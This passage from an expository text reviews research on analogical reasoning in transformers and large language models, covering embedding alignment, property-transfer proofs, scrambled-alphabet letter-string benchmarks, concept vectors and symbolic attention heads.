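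Minegishi and co-workers likewise suggest that the network needs varied relations to tell the entities apart. This is a serious limitation because ordinary relations such as "mother of" hold between many pairs. People can still find counterparts in two family trees by using the whole pattern of relations.

### Dirichlet energy and the added vector

To see what changed inside the network, the researchers measured how close the embeddings of counterparts were. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, is

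E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 if they are not. The energy is thus the sum of the squared distances between counterparts.

Here is an example with two dimensions:

| First set | Embedding | Second set | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| captain | (1, 0) | headteacher | (1, 1) |
| sailor | (3, 0) | teacher | (3, 1) |
| ship | (4, 2) | school | (4, 3) |

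Each entity is 1 unit from its counterpart, so the energy is 3 if we count each pair once. If the teacher were at (0, 4) instead, its squared distance to the sailor would be 9 + 16 = 25, and the energy would be 27.

In this example, the step from each entity to its counterpart is (0, 1). If f has the embedding (0, 1), the network can complete "sailor, f" by adding f's embedding to the sailor's, (3, 0), which gives the teacher's embedding. A transformer can do this in one layer. Attention copies information about the sailor to the position of f, the network adds it to f's vector, and the sum matches the output vector for "teacher". This is the same arithmetic as in word-vector analogies, except that training on counterparts directly rewards it.

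Low energy does not guarantee that the addition will work. If the teacher were at (3, −1), the energy would still be 3, but adding f to the sailor would miss. Minegishi and co-workers therefore also measured the cosine similarity between f and the step from each entity's embedding to its counterpart's output vector. During training, the energy fell first, then attention from f to the entity increased, and the cosine similarity rose with the network's success on analogies.

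Another analysis suggests that f changes which set an entity belongs to and little else. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from two entities' embeddings whether a given relation held between them, with 81.1% accuracy. During training, the direction of f came to have very little effect on this classifier. The embeddings thus seem to keep an entity's place in the pattern separate from its set, much as Thibodeau and co-workers proposed for their two families.

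*A Unifying Perspective* on such representations helps explain why addition works so well in cases like this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes networks trained on short sequences of digits. Their codes for whole sequences obeyed analogies such as

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

in 99.2% of tests. If a sequence's code is a sum with one vector for each digit in its position, the vectors for "3 first", "1 second" and "0 third" cancel out, and the right ones remain. By the same reasoning, if an entity's code is one vector for its role plus one for its set, adding f only has to exchange the sets.

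The energy measure has weaknesses. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), who had used it earlier to study language models, point out that it is zero if every item has the same vector. It also depends on the vectors' length, which can keep growing after the network has learned the task. When the network's ability to make analogies faded in the version with 1,000 labels, the energy rose again, but longer vectors could account for some of that rise. Minegishi and co-workers acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational and that changing the embeddings directly would be a stronger test.

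### Checks on pretrained language models

The same group looked for this alignment in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They gave the models a puzzle about made-up entities. Entity 1 has relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. They then stated that entity 1 corresponds to entity 6 and asked what corresponds to entity 3. The model with 2 billion weights gave the correct answer, entity 7, a probability of 74%.

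The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so the researchers tracked its activity from layer to layer instead of through training. In the later layers, the vectors of counterparts moved closer together, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama models, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

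However, a model could solve the puzzle without this mechanism. Both 3 and 7 come directly after the letter b, so a model could find that b comes before 3 and then look for the other entity that follows b. Larger versions of the puzzle are even easier because they give every counterpart except the last. In one, the prompt states that 3 corresponds to 7 and then asks about 4, so a model that counts upwards will correctly choose 8.

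Small changes to the notation also made the 2-billion-parameter model fail. With labels like those in the artificial task, the right answer fell to 27%, below a wrong answer at 41%. When bare numbers replaced the marked entities, the right answer fell to 9%.

A model may represent a structure without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a long list of words that traced a path through a hidden grid. The models' vectors came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps down", and asked for a new case. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so they could learn the rule but made little use of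 the grid in their own vectors. A drop in Dirichlet energy is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer depends on the alignment.

A different kind of alignment also exists. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures in the smaller Gemma 2 model. If each temperature's vector were the vector for the matching state of water plus a constant f, then any step between two states would equal the matching step between temperatures:

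(boiling + f) − (icy + f) = boiling − icy

The cosine similarity between matching steps would then be 1, but on average it was 0.07.

Still, the two subjects had a similar internal pattern. Cowley and co-workers measured how similar every step within one subject was to every other step, then checked whether the ranking carried over to the other subject. For example, if the step from icy to boiling water was more like the step from cold to hot than like the step from cool to warm, the same tended to hold for the matching temperatures. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Yet boiling water and 100 °C shared none of their 20 most active internal features.

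This is closer to Gentner's idea of analogy than a small distance between counterparts is, because the match depends only on how the items on each side relate to one another. But it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern to answer questions, and the researchers chose which items to match.

### Passing on a property

The second study gives a mathematical proof for a simpler kind of inference. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, define an analogical argument as follows: two entities share some properties, one of them has a further property, and so the other probably has it too. For example, a network might learn three facts:

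- Chairs are used for resting.
- Sofas are used for resting.
- Sofas are furniture.

The test is whether the transformer concludes that chairs are furniture. The training data includes many such groups of facts, each with its own entities and properties, but none of the conclusions.

Each entity and relation starts as a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, so the vector for "chair" is initially no more similar to the one for "sofa" than to any other. The network has an attention layer, a matrix V that transforms each vector, and a final layer that scores the possible answers. Xu and co-workers train the attention layer and V first and the final layer afterwards to make the proof manageable.

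The main theorem covers training on all the facts together, with the facts about shared properties repeated κ times. Let N be the number of groups. If κ and the number of dimensions are large enough, and the starting weights and learning rate are small enough, then with high probability training reaches a point where

- the error measure on the training facts is at most 0.01/(κN), and
- the network draws every one of the N missing conclusions correctly.

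A second result explains why. If aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the two entities in group i, then after the first stage of training

cos(Vaᵢ, Vaᵢ′) = 1 − o(1)

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger. In other words, V turns two vectors at right angles into vectors that point in almost the same direction.

The recoded chair and sofa become similar because they share an answer. Early in training, each "chair, used for" example moves the recoded chair towards the final layer's weights for "resting", and each "sofa, used for" example moves the recoded sofa the same way. Suppose the recoded chair starts at (0.1, 0, 0) and the recoded sofa at (0, 0.1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. If training adds (0, 0, 1) to both, they become (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), and their similarity rises to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. When the final layer then learns that sofas are furniture,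 it gives nearly the same answer for chairs.

The network generalises by similarity, as in the earlier example of the black square, but here the similarity comes from training. The network can learn this similarity because chairs appeared in a training fact. The vector for a new entity that appeared in no training fact would still be at right angles to all the others.

### Why the order of the facts matters

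The theory predicts that the network will fail if it learns the facts in the wrong order. Suppose it first learns that chairs are used for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are used for resting. At first, chairs and sofas have no answer in common, so nothing aligns them. Xu and colleagues proved that the network can fit all the facts in this order and still do no better than chance on the conclusions. It succeeds if it learns both facts about resting before it learns that sofas are furniture.

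The proof depends partly on the simplifying assumption that V stays fixed in the second phase. But the effect also appeared when the researchers trained every layer throughout. GPT-2, for example, drew all the conclusions in the good order and 0.7% in the bad one.

The order effect shows that the transformer does not compare chairs with sofas when it answers. The three facts it learns are the same in either order, so a program like Gentner's, which compares descriptions when it receives a question, would give the same answer in both cases. The transformer's answer depends on whether training has already given chairs and sofas similar internal representations.

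Xu and co-workers also treat two-step inference as analogy. If a captain leads a sailor and the sailor works in a ship, the network can pass "works in a ship" from the sailor to the captain if their codes are similar. This required extra training facts that pair the sailor with itself. GPT-2 completed 99.7% of the two-step inferences with these facts and none without them. Minegishi and colleagues' transformers completed two-step inferences without such facts, but they trained on 90% of the combined facts and received both relations in the question. In Xu and co-workers' experiment, training included no combined facts and the question named only the second relation.

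### Models with up to 8 billion weights

The researchers then fine-tuned three pretrained language models on sentences about real things, such as furniture, fruit and insects. The table gives the share of correct conclusions:

| Model | All facts together | Shared properties first | A shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
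| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The bad order gave the worst result every time, as the theory predicts. But the pretrained models did far better in that order than the transformers trained on artificial facts. Their pretraining data probably already included the fact that chairs are furniture, so these scores are weaker evidence about what they learned from the new facts.

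The evidence about similarity inside the larger models is also weaker. Llama did better when trained on shared properties first than when trained on all facts together, even though its representations of the paired entities were slightly less similar (0.80 versus 0.82). In Qwen 3, the usual similarity measure separated the three training orders less clearly, so Xu and colleagues kept only the most active 20% of certain units. The similarities were then 0.38 for each of the two orders that worked well and 0.27 for the one that worked poorly.

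In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used invented people to test transfer more cleanly. They taught five language models each person's city, but the language of only a fifth of the people. The models then ranked ten possible answers for the others, with 0 as the top rank. When the links between cities and languages were real, the correct answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between a person's country and a programming language. In 18 of 20 such tests, the intended answer's average rank was 2.1 or better, while guessing would give an average of 4.5.

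Transfer through shared facts doesn't depend on whether the connection makes sense. Xu and co-workers accept this, and say they measure whether a property transfers, not whether the conclusion is true. In one of their examples, the network learns the false premises that pikas, which are actually mammals, have feathers and are birds. It should then conclude that finches, which also have feathers, are birds.

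### Is this relational extrapolation?

The two studies test different things under the name of analogy:

| | Minegishi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the paired entities share | Relation labels, with different partners | The same relation to the same thing |
| Solved analogies in training | Nine out of ten by default | None |
| What the network must supply | The counterpart | A further property |
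| How training relates the codes | They differ by a roughly constant vector | They point in nearly the same direction |

In Gentner's terms, the chair and the sofa share an attribute because both relate to the same thing, resting, whereas the sun and the nucleus have different things orbiting them. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers "A is to B as C is to D" if we treat each pair as a single object. This is formally correct, but treating a pair that way turns the relation within it into a property of one object, so the network no longer has to work out which item fills which role. The experiments provide good evidence of learned similarity but little evidence about relational extrapolation.

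The task with two sets is closer to analogy because the sailor and the teacher have different partners and only the pattern matches. The task also bears on Gentner and Markman's doubt that closeness between vectors could track similarity of structure. After training, closeness tracked structure well enough to find a missing counterpart.

But the training data helped the network a lot. It included the counterparts of the other nine entities and 18 single-relation facts involving the entity in the test question. Every token in the question had appeared in training and only the combination was new, so the test lies inside Marcus's training space. Blank had made the same objection to the first family-tree experiment before withholding every pairing between two of six families.

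Leaving out 90% of the counterparts makes the task much closer to a test of relational extrapolation. With ten entities in each set, one solved pair remains, such as the captain and the headteacher. That pair is enough to show what f should do, and the relations determine the other counterparts. Because both sets use the same relation labels, a program could find the counterparts by matching the two patterns, even without a solved pair. The transformer had also learned those relations, but it never found the missing counterparts.

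## Do language models solve analogies by relation or by familiarity?

Large language models answer many analogy questions correctly, but their training text may contain similar questions and their answers. To find out how much this helps, researchers have tested the models on puzzles in made-up alphabets and studied their internal activity. Researchers need separate evidence to show that a model is accurate, that it stays accurate when the symbols or their order are unfamiliar, and that it gets its answers by representing the relation.

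### Letter-string analogies

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simplified domain for studying how people make analogies. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. The answer ijke also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with e", so researchers count as "correct" the answer they consider the most abstract.

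Some versions require the solver to reinterpret the target. For iijjkkll, the solver has to treat each pair of letters as one item, which gives iijjkkmm. In one puzzle that goes from letters to words, the solver has to decide what "cold, cool, warm" should change to if abc changes to abd.

To make the alphabet itself unfamiliar, researchers scramble it and show the new order with each problem. Several studies have used this one:

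- Letters 1 to 13: x y l k w b f z t n j r q
- Letters 14 to 26: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

Suppose that bfzt changes to bfzn. We can work out what pdic should change to as follows:

1. Only the last letter of the source has changed, from t to n.
2. In the scrambled alphabet, n comes directly after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor.
3. The last letter of the target is c, and s comes directly after c. The answer is pdis.

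Someone who relied on the ordinary alphabet would answer pdid. A harder version uses a step of two, so if qahv changes to qahm, skipping g, then kwbf should change to kwbt, skipping z.

A scrambled alphabet tests whether a model can apply "next" to an order given in the prompt after learning a different order in training. Every letter is familiar, so these puzzles don't test generalization to held-out symbols.

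### The claim about GPT-3

Taylor Webb, a psychologist who had earlier helped design the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022). The paper compared GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, with university students on four kinds of analogy. GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks.

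On letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of 57 students. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on Digit Matrices, a text version of Raven's grids with numbers in place of shapes, although the best student solved every problem. People did better than GPT-3 at recognising analogies between stories.

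GPT-3 and the students also tended to do poorly on the same types of letter-string problem (r = 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems. They had designed the Digit Matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them.

### The scrambled alphabet

The reasoning behind the first challenge comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested language models on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. A model should do about as well on both versions if its procedure is general, and worse on the altered one if its procedure only suits the usual conditions. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but worse than on the originals, so their skills seemed to be partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

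Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied this idea to letter strings, using the scrambled alphabet above and a step of two. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well on it as on the ordinary puzzles.

The two types of problem that GPT-3 could still solve were removing a repeated letter, as in changing ttjqhg to tjqhg, and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West point out that neither requires the solver to produce a new letter. Removing a repeated letter doesn't depend on the alphabet's order, only on noticing that two letters are the same. GPT-3 was thus much better at recognizing identical letters in the scrambled alphabet than at working out which letter came next.

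Scrambling was not the only difficulty, however. With the larger step, GPT-3's accuracy fell on most types of problem even in the ordinary alphabet.

Hodel and West also objected to judging models against human scores. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but we wouldn't conclude that children can't reason about new problems. Likewise, outscoring students doesn't show that a model reasons as they do.

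### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled puzzles test something besides analogy. They argued that solving the puzzles requires converting letters into positions in the list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. In a paper published in a journal in 2025, they tested this explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code.

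GPT-4 typically used the code to look up each letter's position. In the problem with qahv and qahm, it found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17 (counting from zero), so it moved the last letter of kwbf two places as well. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. The reported errors imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two, not significantly different from people. Without code, it did much worse than people.

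Memory of published problems can't easily explain this result, because GPT-4 did about as well with a second scrambled alphabet made for the study. Of its 50 errors, 23 also followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting problem, for example, xklyw changes to xylkw, and the intended answer for hrqaj is jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also turns xklyw into xylkw, and that rule would give haqrj.

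However, the improvement might have come partly from written reasoning, which GPT-4 was allowed to do before answering only when it could use code. Otherwise, it had to give just the answer. The code also did some of the reasoning that the puzzle was meant to test, much as running a program does the extrapolating in the ARC-AGI systems described earlier.

One detail does support the explanation about counting. On problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed the step was one without using code to check. In the tenth, it checked and answered correctly.

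### Lewis and Mitchell's wider tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) argues that these puzzles don't require counting. To find what follows c in a reordered alphabet, a solver can look for c in the list and read the next letter, without knowing that c is the 24th. Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models could do this by asking them directly for the next letter, and GPT-4 was right every time, even for letters that had moved.

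They also varied the puzzles more systematically. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and further "alphabets" made of symbols that aren't letters. Their 263 participants and three GPT models also faced problems with up to three further complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets tested, including the ordinary one:

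| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People solved the simplest problems about equally well with every kind of alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did especially badly with symbols. People's advantage was largest on these problems, where the source and target are most alike. It shrank when the solver had to see the target in a new way, because most people failed too. This suggests that the models' main weakness was in using an unfamiliar order, more than in finding a distant analogy.

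The check on single letters makes trouble with counting an unlikely cause of the failures on puzzles with a step of one. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood the puzzles and lacked only a concept of "next". The models had to find the change, name the rule and apply it to another string, all without writing anything down. They may have been able to do each task separately but not combine them.

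Lewis and Mitchell also altered two of the other tasks from the GPT-3 study. For the Digit Matrices, they replaced the digits with symbols or moved the gap away from the bottom-right corner:

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Using unfamiliar symbols made little difference here, which counts against the idea that these models could handle only familiar material. However, the symbol version left out problems with rising or falling numbers, because symbols have no natural order. Moving the gap did make a difference, although GPT-4 could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions. When the gap comes last, the answer continues the text, which is what language models are trained to do.

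Each of the 18 problems in the story task asks which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was biased toward the story that came first. It got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original sentence by sentence, accuracy fell from 86% to 72% for GPT-4 and from 78% to 70% for people. With so few stories, we can't tell whether the rewording really affected GPT-4 more, but the matching wording seems to have helped both somewhat.

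### Scores in 2026

The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now history. In November 2026, Long and colleagues reported results for five recent models on scrambled-alphabet puzzles of the kind used in the reply about counting. Each configuration faced 1,200 problems, 100 for each of six tasks at each of two step sizes:

| Model | Step of one | Step of two | Weakest task with a step of two |
|---|---|---|---|
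| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extend the sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Fix the sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Fix the sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Fix the sequence, 7% |

People scored 51.5% with a step of two in the earlier study. Four of the five models scored higher, but Long and colleagues did not test people in their own study, so the comparison is only rough.

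GPT-5.4's result shows that a language model can solve such puzzles reliably. It is also consistent with the idea that earlier models were limited by how much reasoning they could do before answering. With a step of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 99.17% at its highest. But taking more time didn't guarantee accuracy, since GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five models and the least accurate.

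Some of the low scores may understate the models' ability. In one task, "fixing" a sequence means replacing a letter that is out of order. In the earlier study, GPT-4 gave the intended answer to none of ten such problems with a step of two, but all ten of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer and did not check whether the errors followed another rule. Without the fixing task, Qwen's score with a step of two would be about 75%.

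All the problems used the same scrambled alphabet, and a model might do worse with another order, or with symbols instead of letters. This order might also have been in the model's training data, since Hodel and West's alphabet and problems have been online since 2023. If a model has memorised that n follows t in this alphabet, the order is no longer unfamiliar. Using a new alphabet for every problem would rule this out. The puzzles also had none of the complications, such as doubled letters, that people found hard.

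Recent systems do well on ARC-AGI puzzles with new rules, so memorising one alphabet probably doesn't fully explain a score of 99%. But we can't determine from accuracy alone how GPT-5.4 reached its answers. To study that, researchers have turned to models whose internal activity they can record and change.

### Concepts with a reusable representation

If a model has a concept of "opposite", we might expect the same internal pattern whether it answers in English, answers in French or chooses from a list. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for such patterns in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

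Earlier researchers made what they called function vectors by identifying the attention heads that most affected a model's answers on a task and adding up those heads' average outputs. Adding the function vector for opposites to a model's activity as it reads "fast:" can make it answer "slow". But Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors depend heavily on the format of the question. The vectors for multiple-choice questions about opposites were close to those for multiple-choice questions about categories, and far from those for open questions about opposites.

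They therefore chose the heads differently. For each head, they made a table of how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They compared this table with an ideal one that had a 1 where two prompts used the same concept and a 0 elsewhere. The better the two tables agreed, the more the head's output depended on the concept and the less on the format. They then added up the outputs of the three heads whose tables agreed best with the ideal to get a concept vector.

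Concept vectors for "opposite" and "category of" were fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Some were correct even when the model's answer was wrong, so a model can represent the relation and still fail to use it.

To test whether the vectors affect answers, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models a list in which some words came with their opposites and others with their French translations. Adding the concept vector for "opposite" made the models more likely to give an opposite for the next word. A vector taken from French prompts worked as well as one from English prompts, but one from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. When the prompt contained no examples, concept vectors produced the right answer 14% of the time in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one, compared with 50% and 58% for function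 vectors.

"Previous" and "next" had no such common pattern. The best head's agreement with the ideal table was 0.75 for the verbal concepts but only 0.16 for these two. Yet the larger model scored 98% on questions like "What comes after Monday?" It seems to have learned many ordered lists without using one shared representation of "next".

The larger model also did poorly on letter strings that required "next":

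| Alphabet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% |
| 2 letters moved | 10% |
| 5 letters moved | 5% |
| 10 or 20 letters moved | 0% |
| Symbols | 15% |

Each score comes from only about 20 prompts, and guessing would score 10% on the symbols, so the last figure means little. The decline from 35% is more convincing, and we would expect it if the model depended on a memorised alphabet.

But the method can only find a concept that has roughly the same vector in every task. As the circle of month names showed, a model can represent "next" by how it arranges the items, with no separate vector for the relation. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed such a representation.

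### Attention heads that handle variables

Results differ when the relation is sameness. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3, also with 70 billion weights, completes the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. The model was right 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, nearness could not help the model as it does in word analogies.

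Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. Take the prompt "ga ti ga, wo fe wo, de ko", where the answer is "de":

1. In the early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** compare the third item of each example with the earlier ones. At the second "ga", they find a match in first place. They pass on that position instead of the syllable, so the model now has a code for "same as the first item", or role A.
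2. In the middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** look back at the third items of the complete examples. Both had role A, so these heads predict that role A comes next.
3. In the later layers, **retrieval heads** look up which item has role A in the unfinished example. It is "de", and the model gives that as its answer.

This is close to the design of the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which stored roles and items separately. But in Llama the arrangement developed through training on ordinary text.

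The main evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. "Ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga" both end in "ga", but the final "ga" matches the first item in one and the middle item in the other. Copying an attention head's output at the final "ga" from one prompt to the other should switch the model's answer if the head codes the position of the matching item, but should have no effect if it codes only the syllable.

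Yang and colleagues measured the effect as follows:

s = (score of switched answer − score of original answer, after copying) − (the same difference before copying)

For example, suppose the model first gives the original answer a score of 8 and the switched answer a score of 3. The switched score minus the original score is −5. If copying changes the scores to 4 and 7, the difference becomes 3, so s, the change in the difference, is 8. Fairly few heads had a large effect, and they appeared in the expected layers and positions.

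The heads were also necessary. As Yang and colleagues disabled more of the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same result.

This is strong evidence of a relational mechanism, because changing the code for a role changed the answer as predicted. But the code is not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two types of head also carry some information about which token filled the role. The symbolic induction heads are also largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82), and Opiełka and co-workers found that these vectors depend on the format of the question.

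The tokens were arbitrary, but all of them came from the model's vocabulary, and most had probably occurred often in its training text. A token that never occurred in training might cause much more trouble, as the reserved symbols in Gemma showed.

The two studies of Llama are compatible, because attention can easily detect a match between two items, but to find the "next" letter in a scrambled alphabet, the model has to read the order from the prompt. GPT-3 similarly could remove repeated letters but not find successors. A model may therefore solve one kind of analogy by relation and another by familiarity.

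### Do models know more about stories than they say?

The studies so far used very short problems. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested analogies between stories. In one example, someone looks back gratefully on the hardships of starting a business, and in another story a young presenter becomes stronger through repeated setbacks. The two count as analogous because they illustrate the same proverb. The task is to rank a set of stories so that the true analogies to a given story come first.

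The score is average precision, which is 1 if all the true analogies are ranked at the top. If there are two true analogies, ranked first and third, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, so the average is 0.83.

McGovern and colleagues compared two ways of ranking stories with small Llama models. They asked the model to score each story, and they trained a probe, a simple classifier that ranks the stories from the model's internal vectors. If a probe does much better than the model's own answers, the model may contain information that it doesn't use. The researchers also tested a second task, finding phrases with parallel wording in Latin sermons.

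| | Story analogies | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Small Llama models, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |

For stories, the probe found no hidden knowledge. When prompted directly, the small models ranked a true analogy above a false one slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

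The probe's advantage over direct answers on parallel phrases could mean that the model has information its answers don't reveal, but the probe may instead have found traces of position in the model's internal vectors. Parallel phrases tend to be close together in a sermon, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98, higher than the probe. Adding the vectors to the distance made practically no difference. The models that answered directly couldn't use distance, because they received the phrases in random order.

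GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the stories, which is good evidence that they can recognise a shared theme. The result is weaker evidence that they match relations, because some of the true analogies also had similar characters or settings, and the reported scores don't separate these analogies from the more distant ones.

### Accuracy without a relational mechanism

Donvito and Lieto (2026) argue in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that even a perfect match with human answers would not show that a model reasons as people do. To implement Gentner's theory, they say, a model must pair each item with at most one other, pair items that fill the same roles in matching relations, prefer connected systems of relations, and infer new facts about the target. The heads in Llama keep track of which item fills which role, but ABA patterns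 have no higher-order relations, so they can't be used to test whether Llama prefers connected systems.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns to find out when a mechanism like Llama's develops. A network received one complete example and had to finish another. To test for a general code for the rule, they recorded the average internal activity at the third item for each pattern. They then subtracted the ABA average from a network's activity on ABA problems, added the ABB average, and measured the share of answers that switched, which they called the flip rate.

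The flip rate depended on how varied the training data was. These are the results for transformers when they first reached 95% accuracy:

| Tokens in training | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

In the second row, the network reached high accuracy without the general code. It solved new problems made from its 100 tokens, apparently by using statistics about individual tokens. With much longer training, its flip rate rose sharply, indicating a change in method that could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

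A further experiment tested robustness by restricting some tokens to role A and others to role B during training. If every token has a fixed role, the network can infer the pattern from the third item alone, without comparing it with the others. At every level of this bias, the networks were highly accurate on new problems that kept the same roles. When the test reversed the roles, networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed. Those with a much larger vocabulary succeeded, probably because learning thousands of separate roles is harder than learning to compare items.

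Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than network design. Even a fully connected network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 tokens, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. The test problems apparently used tokens from the training vocabulary, so this result doesn't contradict the proofs that such networks fail on new symbols.

The flip rate is also less direct evidence than the experiments on Llama. It shows that a network has a code for the rule that works across many tokens, but not how the network computes that code. In the small transformers, Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but not the other two types. These networks applied the rule by gradually rotating their internal vectors from layer to layer. It is still unknown how the fully connected network applies the rule.
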